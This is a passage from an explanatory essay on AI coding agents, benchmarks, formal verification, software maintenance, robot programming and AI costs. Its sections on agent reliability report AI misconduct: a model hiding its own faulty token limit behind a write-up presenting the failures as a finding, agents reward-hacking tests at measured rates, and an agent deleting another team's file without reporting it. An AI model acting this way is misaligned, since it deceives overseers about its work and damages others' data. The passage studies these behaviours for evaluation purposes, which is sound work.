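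| Model | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 per cent for its new Claude Fable 5.2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published the same month, put Opus 5.5 at 47.3 per cent. That was almost two points above Opus 5.5's October score, so small gaps between models mean little.

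The benchmark gives a change zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, and otherwise a weighted total of the criteria it meets. An average of 45 per cent could mean that half the changes scored 90 and the rest zero, or that three-quarters scored 60 and the rest zero. The average therefore can't be used in the formula as the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Cognition also sells a coding agent and trains models that compete on the benchmark.

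Human work had faults too. In 80 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the reference answer differs from the change the project actually accepted, often because an audit found an overlooked case. One of Cognition's auditing agents found a security hole in code that a project had already merged.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on jobs its staff do and grades the results by the same standards as staff work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which a reader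 who saw only the write-up might have believed.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to make an agent the only reviewer of what it has written.

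Most of Epoch's tasks are research and design, but its staff found that models do better at coding and data analysis, where the job is clearer. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The saving came once people no longer had to repair each chart, since a model that does 80 per cent of a job well still leaves someone to find the other 20 per cent.

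### Right once and right every time

An agent may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this in 18 models with 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Mistakes in reading images made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the results may be weak evidence about code.

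Occasional slips would produce a fall of about this size. A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each independent try would get five in a row right 86 per cent of the time.

How much this matters to the shop owner depends on how she uses the agent. If she asks it every night what to reorder, and it is right 97 per cent of the time, she can expect about 11 wrong decisions a year and won't know in advance which nights they will fall on. If the agent instead writes a program that makes the decision, the program will do the same thing whenever it gets the same data, so she can check it once and rely on it until something changes.

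### Passing the check without doing the job

Agents sometimes engage in "reward hacking", which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Efroni warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it, and therefore plants loopholes in the tasks and automatically detects when an agent uses them.

Cheating rates vary greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, also gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide.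 Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8.

In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting the deletion. The agent's work would pass a check that measured only free space.

Such rates affect how far a reviewer can trust a result that passes the tests. Suppose an agent does a job properly in 40 per cent of its runs, and every cheat also passes the tests. If it cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs, about 2 per cent of the passing results are cheats. At 8 per cent the share is one in six, and at 50.9 per cent it is more than half.

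The wording of a task also changes how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent cheated.

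One precaution is to keep some tests where the agent cannot read or edit them, as FrontierCode does. This makes cheating harder, but somebody has to write the extra tests, and they have to capture what the customer meant. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly says that automatic graders used to evaluate AI must match the evaluator's intent and resist gaming.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

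Formal verification offers stronger protection because a fairly small program, the proof checker, confirms every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. Until recently, the difficulty was the labour that verification required.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. *seL4* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) reports that designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines.

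"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" reports a proof that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, does only what a mathematical specification allows for every possible input, so the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of machine-level code are correct. Ordinary use and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 faults before verification of the C code began in earnest, and the verification found another 144.

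Language models now do much of the proving. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing faults in them. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, contrasts this with the 20 person-years that seL4 took.

The two projects proved different things, and the new proofs concern security properties. One covers single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, and proves that no input up to a set size can make them crash with a memory error. Heartbleed was a memory error, so such proofs address a serious class of faults. But a compression library could have such a proof and still return the wrong file. The result also doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs.

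The narrower goal helps explain how one project could cover so many libraries. Almost every program should stay within its own memory, so people can work out what that means once and reuse it. But a full specification of a compression library is no use for a library that reads fonts. For the stock program, somebody would have to write down the owner's rule about Christmas cards before anyone could prove that the code follows it.

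A proof checker can't check whether a specification is the right one. If the only requirement is that the stock program must never order more than the stockroom can hold, a program that never orders anything meets it. An agent under pressure to produce a proof could also weaken the statement until it became easy to prove. So people who know what the program is for have to read the specification and the list of assumptions. They can test the specification on examples or prove further consequences from it, as the seL4 team later did when it showed that its specification keeps programs from tampering with each other's data.

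Reading a page of specification is usually much quicker than reading thousands of lines of code, so verification can reduce the work of review, though not eliminate it. Earlier projects suggest that the remaining faults will lie outside the proved code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reported more than 325 faults in widely used compilers, but no wrong translations in the verified part of the CompCert compiler. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reported 16 faults in three verified systems, which lay in the specifications, the verification tools and the assumptions about the surrounding unverified software.

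### Why a correct program goes wrong

A proof that a program is correct stays valid forever, but only under the conditions it assumes. A British till program that added value-added tax at 17.5 per cent was correct on 30 November 2008 but wrong the next day, even though its code hadn't changed, because the rate had fallen to 15 per cent. The same code became correct again in 2010, when the rate returned to 17.5 per cent, and stayed correct until the rate rose to 20 per cent in 2011.

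The computer scientist Meir Lehman explained in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) why this is normal. A program that finds square roots has a fixed specification, and once correct it can stay as it is. A program that runs part of a business has to match a world that keeps changing, so people must keep adapting it or it becomes less and less useful. The program also changes that world. Once the stock program places the orders, the staff may stop looking at the shelves, and mistakes in the stock count that they used to notice will build up.

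Software depends on other software too. In March 2016 a programmer removed left-pad, an 11-line package, from a public software library. The package adds spaces to the start of a piece of text. Developers around the world could no longer build programs that had worked the day before. Most of them had never heard of left-pad, because they used it only through other packages.

In *Characteristics of Application Software Maintenance* (1978), Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins surveyed managers at 69 organisations, who estimated that maintenance took about half of the hours their staff spent on software. The managers put 17 per cent of maintenance down to correcting faults, 18 per cent to adapting programs to changed surroundings, and 60 per cent to improving programs, mostly because users wanted more. Schach and colleagues examined the recorded changes to three products in *Determining the Distribution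 of Maintenance Categories* (2003) and found that corrections made up more than three times as large a share of maintenance as those managers had estimated.

Estimates of the total cost of maintenance vary with what people count. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks put the lifetime cost of maintaining a widely used program at 40 per cent or more of its development cost. He also thought each repair had a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another fault. If that chance is r, and the new faults need repairing too, clearing one fault takes 1/(1 − r) repairs on average, which is 1.25 at the low end and two at the high end.

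Verified programs need upkeep too, since a change to the code can break the proof. Klein and colleagues describe a new feature that affected less than 5 per cent of the kernel's code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the feature interfered with assumptions elsewhere. If models can now both write and repair proofs, this upkeep should take much less work.

### Agents as maintainers

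Maintenance tests agents differently from a single task, because each change has to leave the rest of the program working and the next change has to build on it. If each change has a 98 per cent chance of doing no damage, a program has only a 24 per cent chance of getting through 70 changes undamaged. If each change is 99.5 per cent likely to do no damage, that chance rises to 70 per cent.

Benchmarks for this kind of work appeared in late 2025. In *SWE-EVO*, Thai and colleagues (2025) gave agents the release notes of seven established Python projects and asked them to turn one version into the next. On average, each of the 48 tasks affected 21 files, and 874 tests checked the result. GPT-5 completed 21 per cent of the tasks, compared with 65 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single problem.

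*SWE-CI* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on maintaining a project over many rounds. Each of its 100 tasks covers an average of 233 days and 71 changes from a project's real history. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half.

In both benchmarks the agents start from code that people wrote, whereas in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski et al., 2026) they extend their own. An agent writes a program, then repeatedly receives a new requirement and extends what it has written. The benchmark has 20 problems with 93 stages in total. None of the 11 models solved any problem from beginning to end. In about 80 per cent of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was in a few tangled functions, and in about 90 per cent the code became more repetitive. Asking for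 cleaner code improved the first version but did not stop the code from getting worse as the agents extended it.

All these results come from models from early 2026 or before, so today's agents would probably score much higher. The decline is harder to dismiss, because it may come from how people train the models. A test can reward a change that works right away, but the problems caused by a clumsy change appear only several changes later.

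If programs are cheap to write, an owner could also replace one instead of maintaining it. When the supplier redesigns its web page, the owner could have an agent write a new program from an updated specification. This may well cost less than repairing the old program if it is small and has a complete specification and good automatic tests.

Rewriting a program from scratch works less well when people have used it for years, because they come to depend on behaviour that nobody specified. For example, an accountant's spreadsheet may read the third column of the stock report, and a new program could meet every written requirement while putting something else in that column. Repairing one web connection doesn't change the report, but after a complete rewrite somebody has to check the whole report again.

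## Programming machines that act on physical things

If a rewrite of the stock program goes wrong, the owner can restore yesterday's version. But if a faulty program runs a milling machine's cutter into a clamp, the collision can snap the cutter, ruin the part and knock the spindle out of line, and restoring the old program repairs none of this. Physical trials also take as long as the movement being tested. A computer can run thousands of software tests in a minute, while each test of a 20-minute cut takes 20 minutes.

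Physical things also vary. Castings from the same mould differ slightly in size, cutters wear, and cameras locate objects imprecisely. A robot pushing a pin into a hole might have to be within half a millimetre on either side. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 millimetres, it will miss about one pin in ten. If the errors are half as large, it will miss fewer than one in a thousand. Much of the work of programming physical machines goes into this kind of improvement, by holding parts in exactly the same place, measuring them or making the machine correct itself.

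### What a part programmer decides

A numerically controlled machine tool cuts metal by following coded instructions, without a machinist turning the handles. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated an early one, a milling machine, in 1952. Workshops call the person who writes the instructions a part programmer.

This programmer starts with an engineering drawing, which is a much better specification than the shop owner's. The drawing gives the dimensions of the finished part and how far each may vary, but the programmer still has to decide how to make the part.

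| Decision | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Which cutters to use | A wide cutter removes metal quickly but cannot reach into a tight corner |
| What to cut first | A wall that becomes thin too early bends when later cuts push against it |
| How fast to cut | High speeds wear out the cutter, and low speeds waste machine time |
| Where to clamp the part | A loose part moves, a tight clamp bends it, and the cutter cannot reach the surface underneath |

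The programmer can calculate some settings, such as the spindle speed. If the edge of a cutter d millimetres wide should move through the metal at v metres a minute, the spindle has to turn 1,000v/(πd) times a minute. A 10-millimetre cutter needs about 9,500 turns a minute in aluminium at 300 metres a minute, but about 1,600 in titanium at 50. Other choices depend on experience, and they affect each other. For example, moving a clamp may force the programmer to use a longer cutter, which bends more and therefore has to cut more gently.

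### From APT to AI-written tool paths

Early part programmers also had to work out the cutter's path as a long list of coordinates. To go round a disc with a radius of 45 millimetres, the centre of a cutter with a radius of 5 millimetres must follow a circle with a radius of 50. If the machine can move only in straight lines, the programmer has to replace that circle with short chords. A chord of length L strays from a circle of radius R by about L²/(8R), so to stay within a hundredth of a millimetre, each chord can be at most 2 millimetres long, and one trip round the disc takes 158 moves.

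From 1956 a group at MIT under Douglas Ross worked with aircraft manufacturers on APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a language that would do these calculations. The programmer named the lines and circles on the drawing and described the cutter's path around them. For example, `TLLFT, GOLFT/L1, PAST, L2` meant "keep the tool on the left, turn left along line L1 and go on until you are past line L2". APT worked out the coordinates, and a second program, the postprocessor, translated them into the code of a particular machine.

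In *Origins of the APT Language for Automatically Programmed Tools* (1978), Ross recalled the publicity that followed a demonstration in February 1959. One newspaper said that the machine, which had made an ashtray, could "receive instructions in English, figure out how to make whatever is wanted". APT's vocabulary looked a little like English, but a programmer had chosen the cutter, the clamps, the speeds and the order of the cuts. Like FORTRAN, APT saved people the work of calculating the steps of a method that a person had already chosen.

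Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software later automated more of the job. The programmer no longer describes the shape, because the software reads it from the designer's three-dimensional model. She selects a pocket and a cutter, and the software calculates the tool's path, simulates the cut and warns her if the tool would hit a clamp. It can also recognise standard features such as drilled holes and suggest how to make them.

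AI tools now propose much of the plan as well. Since 2023, the British company CloudNC has sold an add-on called CAM Assist, which suggests cutters, speeds and an order of operations for the programmer to review and complete. The company advertises that it cuts programming time by up to 80 per cent, which is a seller's best case. Suppose a bracket takes five hours to program and another five to clamp, set up, cut slowly for the first time and measure. Cutting the programming time by 80 per cent would reduce the total from ten hours to six.

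### Teaching a robot arm

A milling machine usually works on a block that someone has clamped down. A robot arm often has to pick up the part first, and its program may depend on where a conveyor or a person left it.

In *Robot Programming* (1983), Tomás Lozano-Pérez of MIT described three ways to program a robot arm. In guiding, a person moves the arm through the job and the robot records the positions. Many factories still do this with a teach pendant, a hand-held controller with buttons for moving each joint. In robot-level programming, someone writes a program that specifies movements and uses sensors. In task-level programming, the user would state only the result, such as a washer on a bolt, and software would plan the movements.

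By 1983 companies were selling tools for guiding and robot-level programming. Task-level programming was still research, because it needed complete geometric models of the robot and its surroundings. In *Task-Level Robot Programming*, Reynolds thought it would be feasible by the mid-1990s. His technical forecast may have been reasonable, but it did not address who would pay to measure every bench, bin and cable and keep the model up to date.

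Guiding avoids this problem because a robot arm may return to a recorded position within a few hundredths of a millimetre, but miss a position typed in as coordinates by a millimetre or more. Small errors in the arm's joints and mounting matter less when a person has already corrected for them by eye. But production stops while someone teaches the arm.

Offline programming lets an engineer prepare the job in a simulation while the robot keeps working. The engineer must then correct the positions on site, because the simulated table is never exactly where the real one is.

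In the textbook chapter *Robot programming languages*, John Craig describes robot arms as typically a minor part of an automated process, alongside conveyors, parts feeders and fixtures. A fixture holds each part in the same place, so the robot can repeat its movements without having to locate the part. A new part often needs a new fixture and gripper as well as a new program.

Someone also has to establish that the programmed machine is safe. The main international standard, ISO 10218, requires a risk assessment of the whole application, including the gripper and the objects it holds. An arm that can safely hand sponges to a worker may need a fence if it handles knives, even though the arm and most of its program are the same.

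### Integration and the length of the run

The best-known figures for these costs come from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. Its *World Robotics 2017* valued the industrial robots sold in 2016 at $13.1 billion, and complete systems, including software, other equipment and engineering, at about $40 billion. The federation got the second figure by multiplying the first by about three, so the robot's share of an installation's price, about a third, is a rule of thumb and not a measurement. The other two-thirds includes equipment such as conveyors and fences, so integration work accounts for less than two-thirds of the price.

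Installed systems have fallen in price slowly. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2015 that the cost of a typical robotic spot-welding system in the American car industry fell from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014, a fall of a little over 3 per cent a year.

Much of the cost of setting up a robot doesn't depend on how many parts it makes. The table shows how much a hypothetical set-up cost of $20,000 adds to each part, and how much it would add if it fell to $2,000.

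| Parts in the run | $20,000 set-up | $2,000 set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $400 a part | $40 a part |
| 1,000 | $20 a part | $2 a part |
| 50,000 | 40 cents a part | 4 cents a part |

The shortest production run worth automating equals the set-up cost divided by the saving on each part. If a robot saves $1.50 of labour per part, a $20,000 set-up pays for itself after about 13,300 parts. A car factory may make that many in a few weeks, but a small workshop may have an order for only 50 brackets. Cutting the set-up cost to $2,000 would lower the threshold to about 1,330 parts, which would make automation worthwhile for many smaller manufacturers, but not for an order of 50.

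Machine tools already handle much shorter runs. A standard vice can hold many different blocks, and CAM software has made their programs fairly cheap. Robots would need something similar, such as grippers that suit many parts and programs that still work when a part is slightly out of place.

### How much detail a robot needs

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group planned a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon whose robots would need programming for almost every task. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the plan in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. Engineers on Earth would reprogram the factory by remote control, and it would build copies of itself from lunar materials. Drexler later proposed assemblers that would also copy themselves, but on a much smaller scale.

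To copy itself, the factory would need robots that could assemble other robots. The group visited the robot manufacturer Unimation to find out what this would involve, and Rodger Cliff of NASA described it in an appendix, *Complexity And Level Of Detail In Robot Programming*. He listed 20 steps for building a robot with its computer, from bolting the base to the floor to starting up the finished machine. One of the steps is "Install wrist joint", though the wrist of Unimation's PUMA arm had about 50 parts.

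Cliff also broke down a much smaller job, putting a washer on a bolt:

1. Move to the supply of washers.
2. Grasp a washer.
3. Move to the end of the bolt.
4. Turn the washer square to the bolt.
5. Line up the hole with the bolt.
6. Slide the washer along the bolt.
7. Let go.
8. Move away.

The whole PUMA had about 500 parts. If each part took as many steps to install as a washer, assembling one arm would take about 4,000 steps, but the PUMA's controller could hold only about 1,000 programmed motions.

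These steps also make no provision for mishaps, such as two washers sticking together or one falling on the floor. If each of 4,000 steps had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the robot would complete them all without a mistake only about 2 per cent of the time. A usable program would need many more instructions for detecting and correcting mistakes.

The NASA group nevertheless found no fundamental difficulty with the software, though it expected the programming to be extremely challenging. Charles Spalding of Unimation estimated that five years of adequate funding would probably produce a robot that could assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts. The old robot transfers the construction software to the new one in a single step near the end of Cliff's list.

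### How a robot foundation model learns

A robot foundation model is a neural network trained on data from many robots and tasks. It is meant to control a robot on new tasks with little extra training, and it replaces most of Cliff's written steps with learned behaviour. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google introduced RT-2, a language model that could also take in images and had been trained to produce robot actions directly.

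Developers typically build such a model in three stages.

1. They start with a model trained on text and images, which can already recognise a washer and connect the word with the object.
2. They collect demonstrations. A person steers a robot, or does the job with hand-held grippers, while cameras and sensors record what happens. Each recording has a description, such as "put the washer on the bolt".
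3. They train the model to predict the next short stretch of movement from the latest images and the instruction.

The finished robot makes the movement its model predicts, takes new images and predicts again. If the washer slips, the new images show its new position, and the robot can reach for it there. An arm that only replays recorded positions would close its gripper where the washer used to be.

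One current example is π0.7, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, which former Google DeepMind researchers and academics founded in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 combines a language model that has four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) with an 860-million-parameter network that generates the motions.

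The main difficulty has been finding enough demonstrations. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), a robotics team said that the largest public collection when the team started had about 3,800 hours, mostly from laboratories. The team gathered about 10,000 hours of successful attempts in its first six months.

Another American developer, Generalist, has since collected far more data by not using robots at this stage. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model trained on more than half a million hours of physical interaction, none of it recorded on a robot.

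### Adding a new task

An owner can now give a robot a new job by describing it, demonstrating it once or supplying data for further training. The table compares recent results, though each developer chose its own tasks.

| Model | What people supplied for the new task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0, February 2025 | 1 to 20 hours of data | Enough for a variety of tasks |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Spoken-style coaching, with no demonstrations of the task | Part of a task with an air fryer |
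| GEN-1, April 2026 | About one hour of robot data | 99 per cent success on several simple tasks |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59 per cent on average over 10 short tasks |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | About 50 demonstrations, 5 minutes in all | 83 per cent on the same tasks |

The figures for π0 come from Physical Intelligence. ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills* describes the air-fryer test, in which π0.7 completed part of the task of cooking sweet potatoes. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of this task and coached the robot in words instead. The company says it sees "early signs" of an ability to recombine skills.

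Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports the August results, a success rate of 59 per cent with no retraining and 83 per cent after ten training steps. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps, according to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*. Generalist acknowledges that the tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar, are simple and short. If failures were independent, three such actions in a row would succeed about 21 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 57 per cent at the higher.

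According to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a few seconds of demonstration can show a robot's model what to do now but cannot teach it how to grasp. Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model almost knows. It resembles a programmer calling a routine from a library. The cheap demonstration depends on half a million hours of earlier recordings, and Generalist can spread their cost over every task and customer.

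Demonstrations also help specify a task. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, observes that "put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels should face. A demonstration settles both without the owner having to describe them. But it is only one example. If the owner puts a jar of jam at the left of the shelf, the robot cannot tell whether all jars belong there, only jam, or whichever jar comes first. The six octal numbers left the same ambiguity in program synthesis.

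For precise or reliable work, developers still go through several rounds of training. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes how the company's partners commonly record demonstrations, train the model on them, test it on the robot, and then record more demonstrations to address whatever went wrong. One partner, Almond, makes a two-armed robot that it hopes will eventually build itself. After four days of these rounds, the robot could remove the rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. That is a small part of what Cliff's list required, but nobody had to write out the motions.

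If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, four days of their work adds $80 to each part over a run of 50, compared with $400 for the $20,000 set-up. This leaves out the gripper, the safety assessment and the robot itself. Almond's engineers also knew the machine well because they had built it.

Models are beginning to work on unfamiliar robots too. ForkLog reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts on a type of arm for which it had no laundry data. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announces a model that the company says can control unfamiliar two-armed robots on tasks it was not trained to do, from $3 an hour. However, a model that can attempt a new task may not do it reliably. In an earlier test described in NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5*, the model of that name succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts at 12 new kinds of action, up from 13 per cent for its predecessor.

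### Speed, reliability and paying customers

Robots are also getting faster. RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026) reports that GEN-1 assembles a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for the previous model. On T-shirts, Physical Intelligence found that π0.7 performed similarly to people with hundreds of hours of practice steering robots remotely. Neither result compares robots with people using their own hands, which is the comparison an employer would want.

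At 12.1 seconds a box, the robot makes nearly 300 boxes an hour, and with a 99 per cent success rate it fails about three times. A worker nearby can clear up after a failure if it only crushes some cardboard. But if each failure ruined a $300 casting, failures would add about $3 to the cost of every part, twice the labour saving in the earlier example.

Some robots with these models now do real work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry where a robot ran without help 92 per cent of the time, and a warehouse where another packed 165 items an hour. At 92 per cent, the robot needs help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could look after up to 12 such robots, but only if no two ever needed help at the same time.

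One partner of Physical Intelligence packs online orders with robots and reports steady gains at its customers' sites with each new model. People step in when a robot gets stuck. Another partner uses a wheel loader with nobody inside to fill dump trucks on a commercial job in Utah.

These businesses are still small. By June 2026, Robot.com had nearly 40 of its new wheeled robots in commercial use with about a dozen customers, according to 凤凰网科技's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). The company's main aim for now is to introduce customers to robots and improve their employees' working conditions, with savings on labour to come later.

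*Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investors were considering in October valuing Physical Intelligence at about $20 billion, although it had no revenue. A rival, Skild AI, said in September that its revenue had passed an annual rate of $100 million. Customers are therefore paying for some robot software, but revenue alone does not show whether the robots cost less than the people who would otherwise do the work.

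### Why robots are behind software

Robotics is progressing much as language models did, but people disagree about how far along it is. Lee compares RT-2 in 2023 with GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed researchers what language models might do, and notes that capable coding agents came five years after GPT-3. Paxton sees hints of a similar moment in the results of August 2026. If similarly capable robots also took five years, they would arrive in 2028 by Lee's comparison and in 2031 by Paxton's. This forecast is crude, and the delay could be shorter if AI speeds up the research or longer if physical trials slow it down.

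Coding agents can currently do much longer tasks than robots can. The best agents can finish about half of the tasks that take a person a working week, while GEN-1.5's new tasks last a few seconds. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory that lets its robots do jobs of more than ten minutes. The two scales do not match exactly, because METR's tasks include hours of human thought, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

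Part of the gap comes from data. Programmers had published huge amounts of code before anyone trained a language model on it, but nobody had kept records of how people handle jars and shirts. The difference is shrinking, as collections of such records have grown from thousands of hours to hundreds of thousands in a few years. Each new task also needs less data than before, though the five-minute result applies only to simple actions, with far more failures than a factory would accept.

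Other differences come from the physical world, and more recordings will not remove them. A coding agent can learn from millions of attempts that a computer runs and marks. A million attempts at a 12-second task would take one robot 139 days of continuous work. A hundred robots could finish in about a day and a half, but someone would have to buy them, judge the results and reset the task before each new attempt, for example by unfolding a shirt. Simulation avoids much of this where the physics is well understood. It helps less with soft cloth or sticky labels, which are hard to model accurately.

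Learned control may considerably reduce the cost of fixtures and feeders, because a robot that can see and correct its own errors does not need every part in exactly the same place. The same model would then make both the program and the integration cheaper. A coding agent can also reduce integration costs when it connects a program to the till and the supplier's website, though that work doesn't require rearranging the stockroom.

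The rest of the installation still takes work at each site. Physical Intelligence's model runs on distant computers and the robot has to wait for its instructions, so several early users of the service had trouble with their network connections. 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* describes how companies selling robot models often have to install them on the customer's premises, deliver each project separately and take responsibility for passing the customer's acceptance test. Physical Intelligence hopes that a shared model will save developers from solving the basic problems of movement again for each application, but it still expects warehouse automation, robotic construction and robotic surgery to each take "an entire company".

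## The price of the machine's own work and the time it takes

Physical Intelligence's robots and the shop owner's coding agent both rely on models in distant data centres, and the companies that run them charge for each use. For a coding agent, the bill for a finished task is

cost = tokens per attempt × price per token × number of attempts

Suppose an agent tries to change the stock program and succeeds on its second attempt. If each attempt uses 4 million tokens at an average of $3 per million, the change costs 2 × 4 × $3, or $24.

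The model reads most of these tokens and writes only a few of them. It has no memory of earlier steps, so at every step the scaffold sends it the request and a record of the work so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens over 50 steps and about 10 million over 100. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the reading. Bills rise less steeply, because AI companies discount repeated text and scaffolds can shorten the record by summarising it.

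### What the price has to cover

The price of the machine's work has to cover chips and electricity. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, runs day and night for four years and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling. The chip then costs about 86 cents an hour, and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds 14 cents. A large model needs several such chips, but they can serve many customers at once.

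AI companies also have to recover their research and training costs, which are design costs that all their customers share. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Whatever revenue is left after costs is the company's margin, so the wage that Burkhead expected AI workers to demand goes to the company that owns them.

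### How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI's latest series tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost falls by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI model cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

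The price falls fastest when an ability is new, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 per cent a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other measures show much smaller falls in price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares 21,024 list prices with models' benchmark scores, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates how quickly token prices halve.

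| Measure | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| The same model, month after month (Zhu) | 7% |
| All models on sale, adjusted for ability (Zhu) | 40% |
| Tokens from economy models (Du) | 47% |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% |

The figures differ mainly because they apply to different buyers. Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets roughly the 92 per cent fall, while someone who stays with the same model saves almost nothing. Roodman and Bye also count the tokens needed to answer a question, whereas the other three measures include only the price per token. Zhu's 40 per cent is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 59 per cent.

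None of Epoch's five benchmarks tests programming. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve...* reports that costs on one coding benchmark halved every 1.0 to 2.4 months, depending on the statistical method, which is faster than Epoch's average. But all these benchmarks may overstate the ability of cheap models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

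### How the bill can stay the same

Lower prices reduce a customer's bill only if her use grows more slowly than prices fall. Here the price per token falls tenfold in a year, but the customer moves on to a job that needs ten times as many tokens, so her bill stays the same.

| Job | Tokens | Price per million | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
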